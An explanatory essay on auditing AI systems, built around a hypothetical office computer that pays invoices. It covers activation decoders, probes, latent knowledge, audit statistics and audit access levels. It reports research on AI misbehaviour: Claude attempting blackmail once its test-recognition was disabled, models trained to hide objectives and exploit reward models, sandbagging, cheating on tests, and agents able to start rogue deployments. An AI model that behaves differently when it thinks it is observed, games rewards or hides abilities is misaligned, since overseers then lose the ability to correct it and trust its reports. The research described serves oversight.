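The auditor would prefer to ask, "Whose invoice is the machine about to pay?" and get a sentence back. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues come close to this for language models. They trained a language model to take another model's activations and a plain-English question as input, and to answer the question. On four auditing tasks, such as finding a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, the best decoders did at least as well as earlier methods that read activations.

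Such a decoder can also make things up. Because it is a language model, it can produce "the machine is preparing to pay a supplier" merely because that is a plausible guess about an office computer on a Friday morning. The auditor can test for guessing by asking the same question about a snapshot from another moment. If the answer stays the same when, according to the log, it should change, the decoder is answering from the question without using the state. The firm's logs would also help train the decoder, because they contain the correct answers to thousands of questions about which invoice came next.

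Anthropic's Jacobian lens, released in July 2026, returns single words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a network would change if each internal number changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one matrix per layer, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce later. Some positions give very noisy tables that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort the activations into clusters, fit a table to each cluster and mostly discard the bad ones. Their version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

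Anthropic used the lens to examine a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail a supervisor. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the activations while the model was reading the e-mails, before it had written anything.

This lens works because a language model's outputs are words. A learned computer produces screens, so the same calculation would translate its state into pixel changes. The auditor might get a faint image of a payment form that the machine is likely to draw. That could be quite informative, but it would reveal little about anything the machine never displays.

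*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab. An oversight model would learn from a large collection of experiments on one particular AI system, train on tasks with verified answers, and then answer questions such as whether the system has an objective it would not disclose. It would also turn each question into a testable criterion and produce data that meet it, so that the user has something to check besides the answer. The plan has not yet been carried out, and applying it to a learned computer would first require a large collection of experiments on that computer.

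### Information that is present and information that is used

Suppose the office computer ranks job applications, and a probe can read each applicant's sex from $h_t$ with 99% accuracy. This doesn't show that the computer discriminates. Names and photographs reveal sex, so a state that holds the applications will contain it whether or not the ranking depends on it. (A powerful probe can also compute a fact that the network never computed, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.) To find out whether the computer uses the information, somebody has to change it and see whether the ranking changes.

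The simplest change removes a direction. If $v$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\, v$$

which agrees with $h$ in every other direction. For the payment probe, the engineer could take 200 saved states that each led to a payment, edit them, and let the machine continue in a sandbox. Say that 196 of the unedited copies pay the invoice, and only 31 do after the edit. That looks like strong evidence, but any damage to the state might stop the machine from working. So the engineer also removes the same amount in a random direction. If 194 of those copies still pay, the payment direction really matters. If the edit had left 195 payments in place, the probe had probably picked up a by-product.

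Even then, the conclusion is only probable, because networks often store the same information in several places and an edit that has no effect may have missed the other copies. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

Swapping one representation for another is more convincing than removing one, because researchers can predict the specific new answer. In Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens, researchers replaced Claude's representation of "spider" with the one for "ant", and its answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed four answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. General damage to the network wouldn't produce four correct facts about China. In the blackmail scenario, researchers disabled the "fake" and "fictional" representations, and in some runs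 Claude then attempted the blackmail. So its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, which no transcript would have shown.

For the salary file, the firm can make the swap at the input and avoid decoding the state. An engineer replays Thursday twice with the same random seeds, once with the real salary file and once with every salary altered. If the e-mail about printer paper is identical both times, it can't have revealed which of the two files the machine had read. If it differs, someone needs to examine the difference. The test requires exact replay, and its result covers only these two files and this e-mail. Within those limits, it can show whether the e-mail depends on the salaries, whereas a confidentiality label on the whole state would require blocking all output.

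### Reasoning that never becomes text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it. That text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, but it is often the best evidence available. A learned computer would produce no such text, since all its intermediate steps happen in $h_t$.

Some language models can now reason in their internal activations instead of in text. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues at Meta fed the activations from which a model would normally choose its next word straight back in as its next input. On a test of logical search, the model solved 97% of the problems this way, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in text. On school mathematics it did worse this way, solving 34% compared with 43% in text. The researchers also found signs that one set of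 activations can keep several possible next steps open at once, which is hard to do in a written sentence.

The model built by Geiping and colleagues (2025) is closer still to the equation for $h_t$. It has 3.5 billion weights and passes its state through the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. More passes give better answers on hard problems. For some words the state soon settles, but for others, such as numbers in arithmetic problems, it can move in loops.

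*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu et al., 2025) looked for a readable series of steps in this model's arithmetic and found only limited evidence of one. What could be read depended heavily on the layer of the loop and the decoder. The study covers only one small model, and better decoders have appeared since. Still, it is the published result closest to the auditor's task, and it gives a reason to doubt that methods from ordinary language models will carry over easily.

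### When a decoder reports what people believe

A decoder might work perfectly on every example and still fail when it matters. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. The AI predicts what the cameras will show, and to do so it presumably represents what happens to the diamond. Its makers train a second component, a reporter, to read these representations and answer "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for training by looking at the camera images.

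Two very different reporters fit this training perfectly. One translates what the AI represents about the diamond. The other predicts what a person would conclude from the images. They disagree only if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, and the training set contains no such case because the people who labelled it wouldn't have noticed. If $h$ is the state, $q$ the question and $y$ the label that people gave, both reporters satisfy

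$$R(h_i, q_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every training example } i$$

and so the training has no reason to favour the translator. It may even favour the other reporter, since translating an alien way of representing the world could take more computing than imitating a person.

On the office computer, the screen plays the role of the photograph. A decoder learns from employees' answers to "Did the payment go through?", and employees answer yes when they see the words "payment sent". If the machine displays these words without having made a payment, a decoder that imitates employees will also answer yes.

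For this question, the firm can easily avoid the problem by taking the labels from the bank instead of the employees. It can likewise use an outside record wherever one can settle the question. But no record exists for questions like "Is the machine treating this e-mail as an instruction?" or "Does the machine represent this invoice as a fake?", so the employees' opinions are the only labels available.

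Christiano and colleagues considered penalties that might favour the translator, such as penalties on reporters that are complicated, slow or heavily dependent on what people would see. For each penalty, they could describe a case where it would still favour the wrong reporter. In 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, awarded 32 prizes and 24 smaller honourable mentions for outside proposals, totalling $274,000, but the problem remained open.

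Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without human labels. Their method looks for a direction in the activations that behaves as truth should: a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the activations for the two versions, it minimises

$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Other features, such as what the supplier claims, can be just as consistent as truth. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition, and in their experiments the method often found whichever feature was most prominent, such as the opinion of a character in the text.

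Results are better when a probe is trained on easy cases and tested on others. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes in truthful contexts and applied them to the Bob prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those it was trained on. So the models still represented the right answers in a form that a simple probe could find. However, these errors were artificial, and a network that learned to deceive its overseers during ordinary training might represent the truth in a form that is harder to probe.

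Another approach looks for unusual causes instead of attempting translation. If "payment sent" normally appears because of the bank's reply but today appears through some other route inside the network, the system raises an alarm without identifying the problem. The Alignment Research Center has worked on this since 2022, but it has no method that could run on a large model.

Readable neurons might help here, because nobody trains a neuron to please a labeller. But an AI writes the descriptions of neurons from examples, and people judge whether they sound right, so the same error can recur in any description. Swaps are a better safeguard because they intervene on the machine and test the description against what it does.

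Eliciting latent knowledge remains an unsolved problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on alignment problems that public benchmarks can measure. They contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

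### Decoders after an update

Suppose the firm has a payment probe that works in March, and in April the supplier of the office computer installs new weights. The probe multiplies the 412th number of the state by 2 because that number rose before payments in March. The new $F$ may use that number differently. The probe would still produce scores between 0 and 1, but they might no longer predict payments.

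The evidence about how much changes is mixed. Wilam followed a code model through training and found that the neurons behind each construct kept shifting long after performance had levelled off. Shone and Dunlap, however, found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons had acquired earlier. If that holds for learned computers, decoders may often keep working after a small update and fail after a large one. An operator can't rely on this, because edits to a tiny share of a model's weights have transformed its behaviour.

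Updates that change only the state are harder to judge. The weights stay the same, so each neuron still performs the same calculation, and descriptions of neurons should stay fairly accurate. But the state also holds the installed routines. A newly taught routine could store a pending payment in a different part of $h_t$ from the old one, and a probe trained on the old routine would not detect it. Ordinary drift could have the same effect without any update.

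How often to revalidate therefore depends on the decoder. Revalidating the payment probe takes almost no extra work, because the firm already runs 1,000 test invoices after every update, and each payment the machine proposes in that test is a labelled example. If the probe gives advance warning of all of 300 payments, its miss rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. Real payments between updates also provide labelled examples, because the firm can check the gate's log afterwards to see whether the probe should have raised an alarm. At 50 invoices a week, that yields another 300 examples every six weeks. A sensible rule would be to test before every release, count misses between releases, and retrain the probe as soon as they exceed the limit. All these examples are legitimate payments, so the firm should add some staged frauds.

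Autoencoders and neuron descriptions take more work. The firm could repeat Tigges and colleagues' tests on a random sample of neurons, and renew the whole set only if the results are noticeably worse.

A decoder that answers in words needs a separate test for each type of question. An engineer can easily check its answer to "Which invoice comes next?" against the log. "Is the machine treating this e-mail as an instruction?" has no known answer to compare with, so the firm has to use interventions instead. After each update, an engineer would take states that the decoder describes as "following the e-mail", remove whatever the decoder relied on, and see whether the machine stops following the e-mail.

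## What an outside auditor can establish

So far, everyone checking the office computer has worked for the firm or its supplier, but the firm's bank, its insurer or a regulator may want an independent opinion. An outside auditor usually has less access than an insider, and that access determines which claims an audit can support.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations and the ability to retrain a copy. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documents, code and results of internal tests. A learned computer's behaviour also depends on what has happened to it, so its logs should be considered separately.

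### Outputs only

An auditor with a test copy of the office computer can send it invoices and count the wrong payments. Suppose that each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$. The chance that none fails is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

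3,000 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the same claim requires about 4,750 trials, and with two failures it requires about 6,300.

A machine has to be much better than the claim to pass reliably. One that fails once in 2,000 invoices meets the limit of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it must fail less than about once in 28,000. Suppliers therefore have a reason to repeat the test until they pass. A machine with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 passes only 5% of the time, but over 20 attempts it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The auditor therefore has to report every attempt, including the abandoned ones.

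#### Trials that share a history

These figures assume independent trials, but the office computer's persistent state breaks that assumption. Suppose the machine misdirects payments only after reading a certain kind of supplier e-mail, which arrives in one week out of 20. If the auditor sends all 3,000 invoices to a copy from a week without such an e-mail, the test may find no misdirected payments, because every trial shares that copy's history.

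Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If the auditor tests $m$ invoices after each history, the $n$ trials are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ measures how strongly failures cluster, from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (after a given history, either every invoice fails or none does). With 30 histories, 100 invoices after each and $\rho = 0.1$, the 3,000 trials are worth 275, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. With $\rho = 1$ they are worth 30, and the bound is about 10%.

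If no trial fails, the results give no information about $\rho$, so a cautious auditor counts histories instead of invoices. Supporting the claim "under 1 in 1,000" then takes 3,000 separate histories. If each history has 1,000 one-minute tasks, the test takes 50,000 machine-hours, or about three weeks on 100 machines. A supplier could run this test for each major version, but a single customer probably couldn't.

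The auditor can make the trials independent much more cheaply by restoring the same snapshot before each one, as in the drift test. But the result then covers only that state, and a month later the firm will be using a different one. Let $D$ again be the share of invoices on which the machine's action has changed since approval. Whenever the later machine fails, either the approved machine would have failed too or the action has changed, so

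$$p_{\text{later}} \le p_{\text{approved}} + D$$

If the firm tolerates a drift of one percentage point, 3,000 trials without a failure on the approved state put an upper bound of 1.1% on the later failure rate, and nearly all of that comes from the drift. To certify "under 1 in 1,000" for the machine in use, an auditor has to repeat the trials on its current state.

#### Why Casper and colleagues want more

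Random testing can also miss failures that somebody could trigger on purpose. Casper and colleagues argue that a system has too many possible inputs for an auditor to try them all, so a test set can easily miss rare triggers. A developer who knows the tests can correct the machine's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with black-box access also can't see which component produced a result. For example, an auditor who only watches payments arrive at a test bank can't tell whether the machine behaved well or the gate stopped 40 bad proposals.

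*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work regardless of what is inside the system, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. The first advantage matters a great deal for a learned computer, because nobody has shown that methods for reading its state work. But the tests show how the machine in use would behave only if the test copy has the same state, which an auditor can't confirm from outputs.

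### Logs

With logs, an auditor can check what the machine did instead of estimating what it would do. At 50 invoices a week, the firm makes about 650 payments a quarter, and the auditor can compare every one with the bank statement and the register of approved accounts. The auditor can then say whether any payment went to an unapproved account last quarter, without a confidence interval. The auditor needs the bank statement to catch payments missing from the log.

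If the firm also keeps snapshots, the auditor can start tests from states the machine was actually in, which is better than inventing histories. Hourly snapshots over 13 40-hour weeks give about 520 starting states. But neighbouring snapshots have nearly the same history, so tests from all of them amount to far fewer than 520 independent trials.

An auditor can't use logs to establish how the machine would act in situations that haven't occurred, such as a new kind of fraud, and logs rarely show why it acted as it did. The auditor also can't repeat a logged run if the supplier has switched off the old version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that replication requires lasting access to the same model after newer versions replace it. For a learned computer, the supplier would have to preserve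 the snapshot as well as the weights.

### Internal states and weights

An auditor with the weights can actively search for failures. The network's gradients show how each small change to an input would affect the output, so the auditor can calculate which change to an invoice would do most to redirect the payment, apply it, and repeat. Casper and colleagues note that this works especially well on images, because a program can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another. The office computer takes images of screens as input, so it may be unusually easy to attack this way.

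The auditor can also alter $h_t$ directly and look for states from which the machine misbehaves. If the search finds one, the auditor still has to establish whether any real sequence of inputs leads there. If a thorough search finds none, that is stronger evidence than a search over invoices alone, but it doesn't prove that there is no way to redirect a payment.

#### Searching for a hidden objective

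*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a contest Anthropic ran in 2025 to see whether auditors could find an objective deliberately trained into a language model. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even by exploiting their faults. The training data included invented documents about such faults, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model then added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong, and further training taught it not to reveal why.

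Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. This supports Casper and colleagues' position, but the test covered only one model and four teams. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, it's also unclear which mattered more.

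*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such contests repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers implanted 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, across 56 versions of an open language model, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

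The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. A tool meant to make models more honest cut success to 22.3% overall, because many models then admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

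Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards and often failed to use good evidence, which could explain the apparent contradiction with the human contest. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A sparse autoencoder showed that the model was representing competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". The results suggest that an audit report should describe how the auditors used their access as well as what access they had.

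A clean audit may prove little. Audits of the hardest group of models had an average success rate of 22.2%. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that an office computer has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If an audit with that success rate finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8%.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify models that concealed their abilities. They classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can tamper with some kinds of model in ways that no efficient test can detect.

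### Training data, documents and staff

If tests of the finished machine can't rule out tampering, the auditor can look at how people trained and updated it. For the office computer, the auditor would examine the supplier's training recordings, the employees' Friday demonstrations and the record of updates. An auditor could count how many demonstrations include a second signature, or check whether one supplier appears suspiciously often. The auditor can also learn from interviews that an engineer can install new weights without running the tests, which examining the weights would not show.

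Access to documents also lets an auditor judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. In a May 2026 review, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which an auditor could not have discovered by testing the model.

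With this kind of access, an auditor can find evidence that a supplier followed its own procedures in the cases examined. The auditor can't establish what the machine learned from the data, since a network may learn a rule that nobody intended. The findings also depend on the supplier handing over everything relevant.

### Security and trade secrets

Suppliers have understandable reasons to refuse deep access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor who can see the probabilities behind a model's outputs may be able to work out parts of its design. Auditors who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes up skilled staff's time.

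Casper and colleagues reply that a supplier can run the auditor's programs on its own servers, so the weights never leave them. Where that is too restrictive, auditors can work in a secure room on the supplier's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional penalties can deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards for access and a single contact person for the auditors.

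This seems a good answer for audits on the supplier's premises, but remote access is less settled. Casper and colleagues concede that an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from some combinations of permitted information, and that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure.

An auditor who examines the office computer's live state needs permission from both the supplier, which wants to protect the weights, and the firm, which wants to protect the salaries and contracts in $h_t$. Using a copy trained on invented company data would avoid the firm's objection, but the auditor would then be examining a different machine from the one in use.

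### What aviation accepts in place of code review

Aviation regulators have long relied on outside scrutiny of software, and they now have to scrutinize trained networks too. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to a requirement. This reveals any code without a requirement, which somebody must then justify or remove.

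DO-178C also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the rule is "block if the amount exceeds €10,000 and there is no second signature". Three tests are enough. The program blocks a large payment without a second signature, but allows a small payment without one and a large payment with one.

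Code coverage and traceability reveal little about a trained network. Its code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, so processing a single invoice runs nearly every line. Coverage can therefore be close to 100% after one test, although the auditor has learned almost nothing about how the network handles other invoices. Traceability fails too, because no line of code implements the signature rule.

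The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance" instead, which moves much of the scrutiny from code to data and training. Under its March 2024 concept paper, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover them. They keep separate data for the final test, document how they trained the network, and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. After installing the network on the aircraft's computer, they verify it again, because converting it for that hardware may alter its behaviour. They still trace requirements, but to data and test results instead of lines of code.

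These rules are not yet final. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. At that time, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was still drafting a companion process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its planned first edition covers networks that finish learning before approval.

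A learned computer's state can acquire new routines after approval even if its weights are frozen, so freezing the weights is not enough to qualify it for learning assurance. A developer would have to define the permitted histories as well as the permitted inputs, and show that the data cover both. This requirement is an extrapolation from the aviation approach, and nobody has tried it.

### Who audits now

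Outside audits of AI companies are new and vary widely in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the auditing institute AVERI, defines four assurance levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access and duration | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss | Cost |
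|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs and a few documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Some internals, sample logs and staff interviews, for months | Careless practice and selective reporting of results | Faults in unsampled systems, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
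| 3 | Full access and continuous monitoring, for years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous access, tamper-evident hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They also want each certificate to list the model version and settings it depends on, so that a material change would automatically suspend or downgrade it. This matters even more for a machine whose state changes all day, though someone would have to decide which changes are material.

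METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is probably the best example of what deep access achieves in practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very robust.

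The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR depends on good relations with the companies and is unusually frank about how this affects its work. It admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor important to its assessment.

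A second project lasted from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing the evidence makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others accelerate.

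The access still made a difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the report would have had much less basis for that objection.

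More companies will soon have outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord is voluntary. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

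In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, which is also the target date for the first board reviews, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. Each company also hires its own auditor, which Brundage and colleagues say has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

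None of these schemes, as published, includes examining persistent runtime state. That is reasonable for today's language models, whose weights stay fixed in use and whose working context is mostly text that an auditor can read. Brundage and colleagues' third level comes closest because it includes interpretability research and automatic detection of behavioural drift. The Accord's controls are meant to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly, which an auditor could largely check at the boundary of a learned computer. A bad routine that is stored in $h_t$ but hasn't yet caused an unusual action would probably go undetected.

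### A sample audit for the office computer

The firm could fill this gap by commissioning a limited audit instead of paying for a review of the whole supplier. The numbers in this specification are illustrative because no standard exists.

| Claim | Evidence | Access | Pass mark | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate released no payment to an unapproved account last quarter | Every payment on the bank statement, compared with the approved register | Logs, bank statement | No exceptions | None, but it covers only that quarter |
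| The gate blocks forbidden payments | Code review, plus forbidden payments sent straight to the gate | Gate's source code, test bank | All blocked | Any change to the gate, or one year |
| In its current state, the machine proposes a wrong payment on fewer than 1 in 1,000 typical invoices | Sampled invoices, with the current snapshot restored before each | Sandbox, current snapshot | No failures in 3,300 trials, or one failure and then 2,300 clean trials | 30 days, new weights, or a failed weekly drift test |
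| Fewer than 1% of ordinary months lead to a wrong payment in a ten-invoice test | 300 separately simulated months, each followed by the test | Sandbox, 5,000 machine-hours | No failures | New weights or a newly installed routine |
| The log reproduces the machine's state in at least 95% of hours | 60 randomly chosen hours, replayed from snapshots | Logs, snapshots, weights on the supplier's servers | Every replay matches the next snapshot exactly | New weights, chip or software |
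| Nobody trained the machine to favour a supplier | Search of recordings and demonstrations, interviews, matched invoices from rival suppliers | Training data, staff, sandbox | None; the auditor reports only what the search found | New training data or demonstrations |

The unusual pass mark in the third row reduces needless alarms. Under the simple rule of 3,000 clean trials, a good machine that fails once in 28,000 invoices has a 90% chance of passing each monthly audit, but only a 28% chance of passing all twelve in a year. The two-stage rule raises the yearly figure to about 84% and still gives a machine that fails once in 1,000 invoices less than a 5% chance of passing. The auditor has to set the rule in advance, because adding trials only after seeing a failure would weaken the guarantee.

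The gate is the only component with an explicit program, so its certificate can last a year if nobody changes the code. The certificate for the machine's current state lasts at most 30 days, and one fraudulent e-mail could make it wrong the day it is issued. The bank or insurer should therefore give more weight to the first two rows than to the third.

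## Assigning responsibility when nobody wrote the behaviour

An audit makes a wrongful payment less likely but can't rule one out, so the firm also needs a way to decide who is responsible when one happens. The €8,000 payment that went to the wrong account at 10:42 had several possible causes. Twenty minutes earlier, a fraudulent e-mail had arrived saying that a supplier's bank details had changed. Two weeks earlier, an employee teaching the machine the payment routine had accepted a changed account without telephoning the supplier to check. Since then, the machine had read dozens of genuine notices of new accounts. A manager had let the gate release payments under €10,000 to new accounts without a second signature. The machine's maker had trained it on recordings of office workers who mostly trusted such e-mails.

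The cause of a behaviour could be a user's input, an installed routine, accumulated state, the operator's permissions or the original training, and different people are responsible for each.

### Replaying the payment with one thing changed

An engineer who replays the morning with and without the suspect e-mail can test the other factors the same way, changing one at a time.

| Possible cause | Change in the replay | Main difficulty |
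|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Replace the fraudulent e-mail with an ordinary one | Later clicks may no longer fit what is on the screen |
| Accumulated state | Start from the approved snapshot and supply the facts it lacks | The missing facts may have mattered too |
| Installed routine | Return to the day of the lesson, teach it again with the phone call, and replay the two weeks since | Staff would have given different inputs to a machine that behaved differently |
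| Permissions | Restore the stricter rule at the gate | The result is known in advance |
| Training | Use weights trained without the suspect recordings | Retraining is expensive, and the old state may mean nothing to new weights |

The permissions row differs from the others because the replay can't show that the manager's rule was too loose. A rule that blocked every payment would also have stopped this one, so somebody has to judge what rule a careful firm would have had.

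Suppose the engineer runs 200 replays of each version with different random seeds, and the wrong payment goes out this often (the figures are invented, since nobody has done this with a learned computer):

| | Routine as the employee taught it | Routine taught with the phone call |
|---|---|---|
| With the fraudulent e-mail | 94% | 3% |
| Without it | 2% | 1% |

Removing the e-mail cuts the payment rate by 92 percentage points, and correcting the lesson cuts it by 91. The two effects add up to 183 points, although there were only 94 to explain, because the e-mail and the lesson each had almost no effect without the other. Anyone who ran only one of the two replays would have identified one cause and missed the other.

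Game theory has a standard way to divide such a joint effect, the Shapley value. It averages what each factor adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{e-mail}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3-1)+(94-2)\big] = 47, \qquad \phi_{\text{lesson}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2-1)+(94-3)\big] = 46$$

The shares now add up to 93 points, the whole difference between having both factors and having neither. But they don't measure blame. The fraudster meant to steal €8,000 and the employee forgot a phone call, and hardly anyone would hold them equally responsible.

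Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. If two fraudulent e-mails had arrived that morning with the same account number, the harm would still have occurred in a replay with either one removed, so neither would have looked like a cause. The "but-for" test in law, which treats a defendant's act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, has the same problem. It fails, for example, when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it together.

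The remedy is to change factors in combination. Five factors, each kept or changed, give $2^5 = 32$ versions, and replaying each version 200 times makes 6,400 replays. If each replay covers the 42 minutes since the 10:00 snapshot, that takes 4,480 machine-hours, or about two days on 100 machines. Versions that change the lesson or the training would take far longer, so the firm would probably test the e-mail, the state and the gate thoroughly and say less about the rest.

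### Matthias's responsibility gap

Even a complete table of causes wouldn't settle who deserves blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that for learning machines the answer may be nobody. People ordinarily deserve blame for what a machine does because they control it, meaning that they know enough to predict its behaviour and can choose to change it. The maker or operator of a learning machine can't, in principle, predict what it will do after it has learned, so the paper concludes that they can't fairly be blamed for it. Since society won't give up such machines, it faces harms for which the paper finds no way to assign responsibility using traditional concepts.

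Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every instruction determines each step the machine takes. With a neural network, the engineer chooses the training data but can't read off what the network learned from them. A machine that keeps learning by trial and error while in use makes mistakes as part of normal operation, because it has to try things to find out what works. An office computer that staff teach and that keeps its state from day to day would be close to this last case.

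The argument is strong because it applies even to careful makers. Someone who tested the machine for months still couldn't have said what it would do at 10:42 that morning. But the argument treats predicting each action as the same thing as knowing the risk. The firm can't tell from its test invoices which payment will go wrong, but it can use them to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will. Similarly, an airline can't predict which engine will fail, and people still blame it for skipping maintenance.

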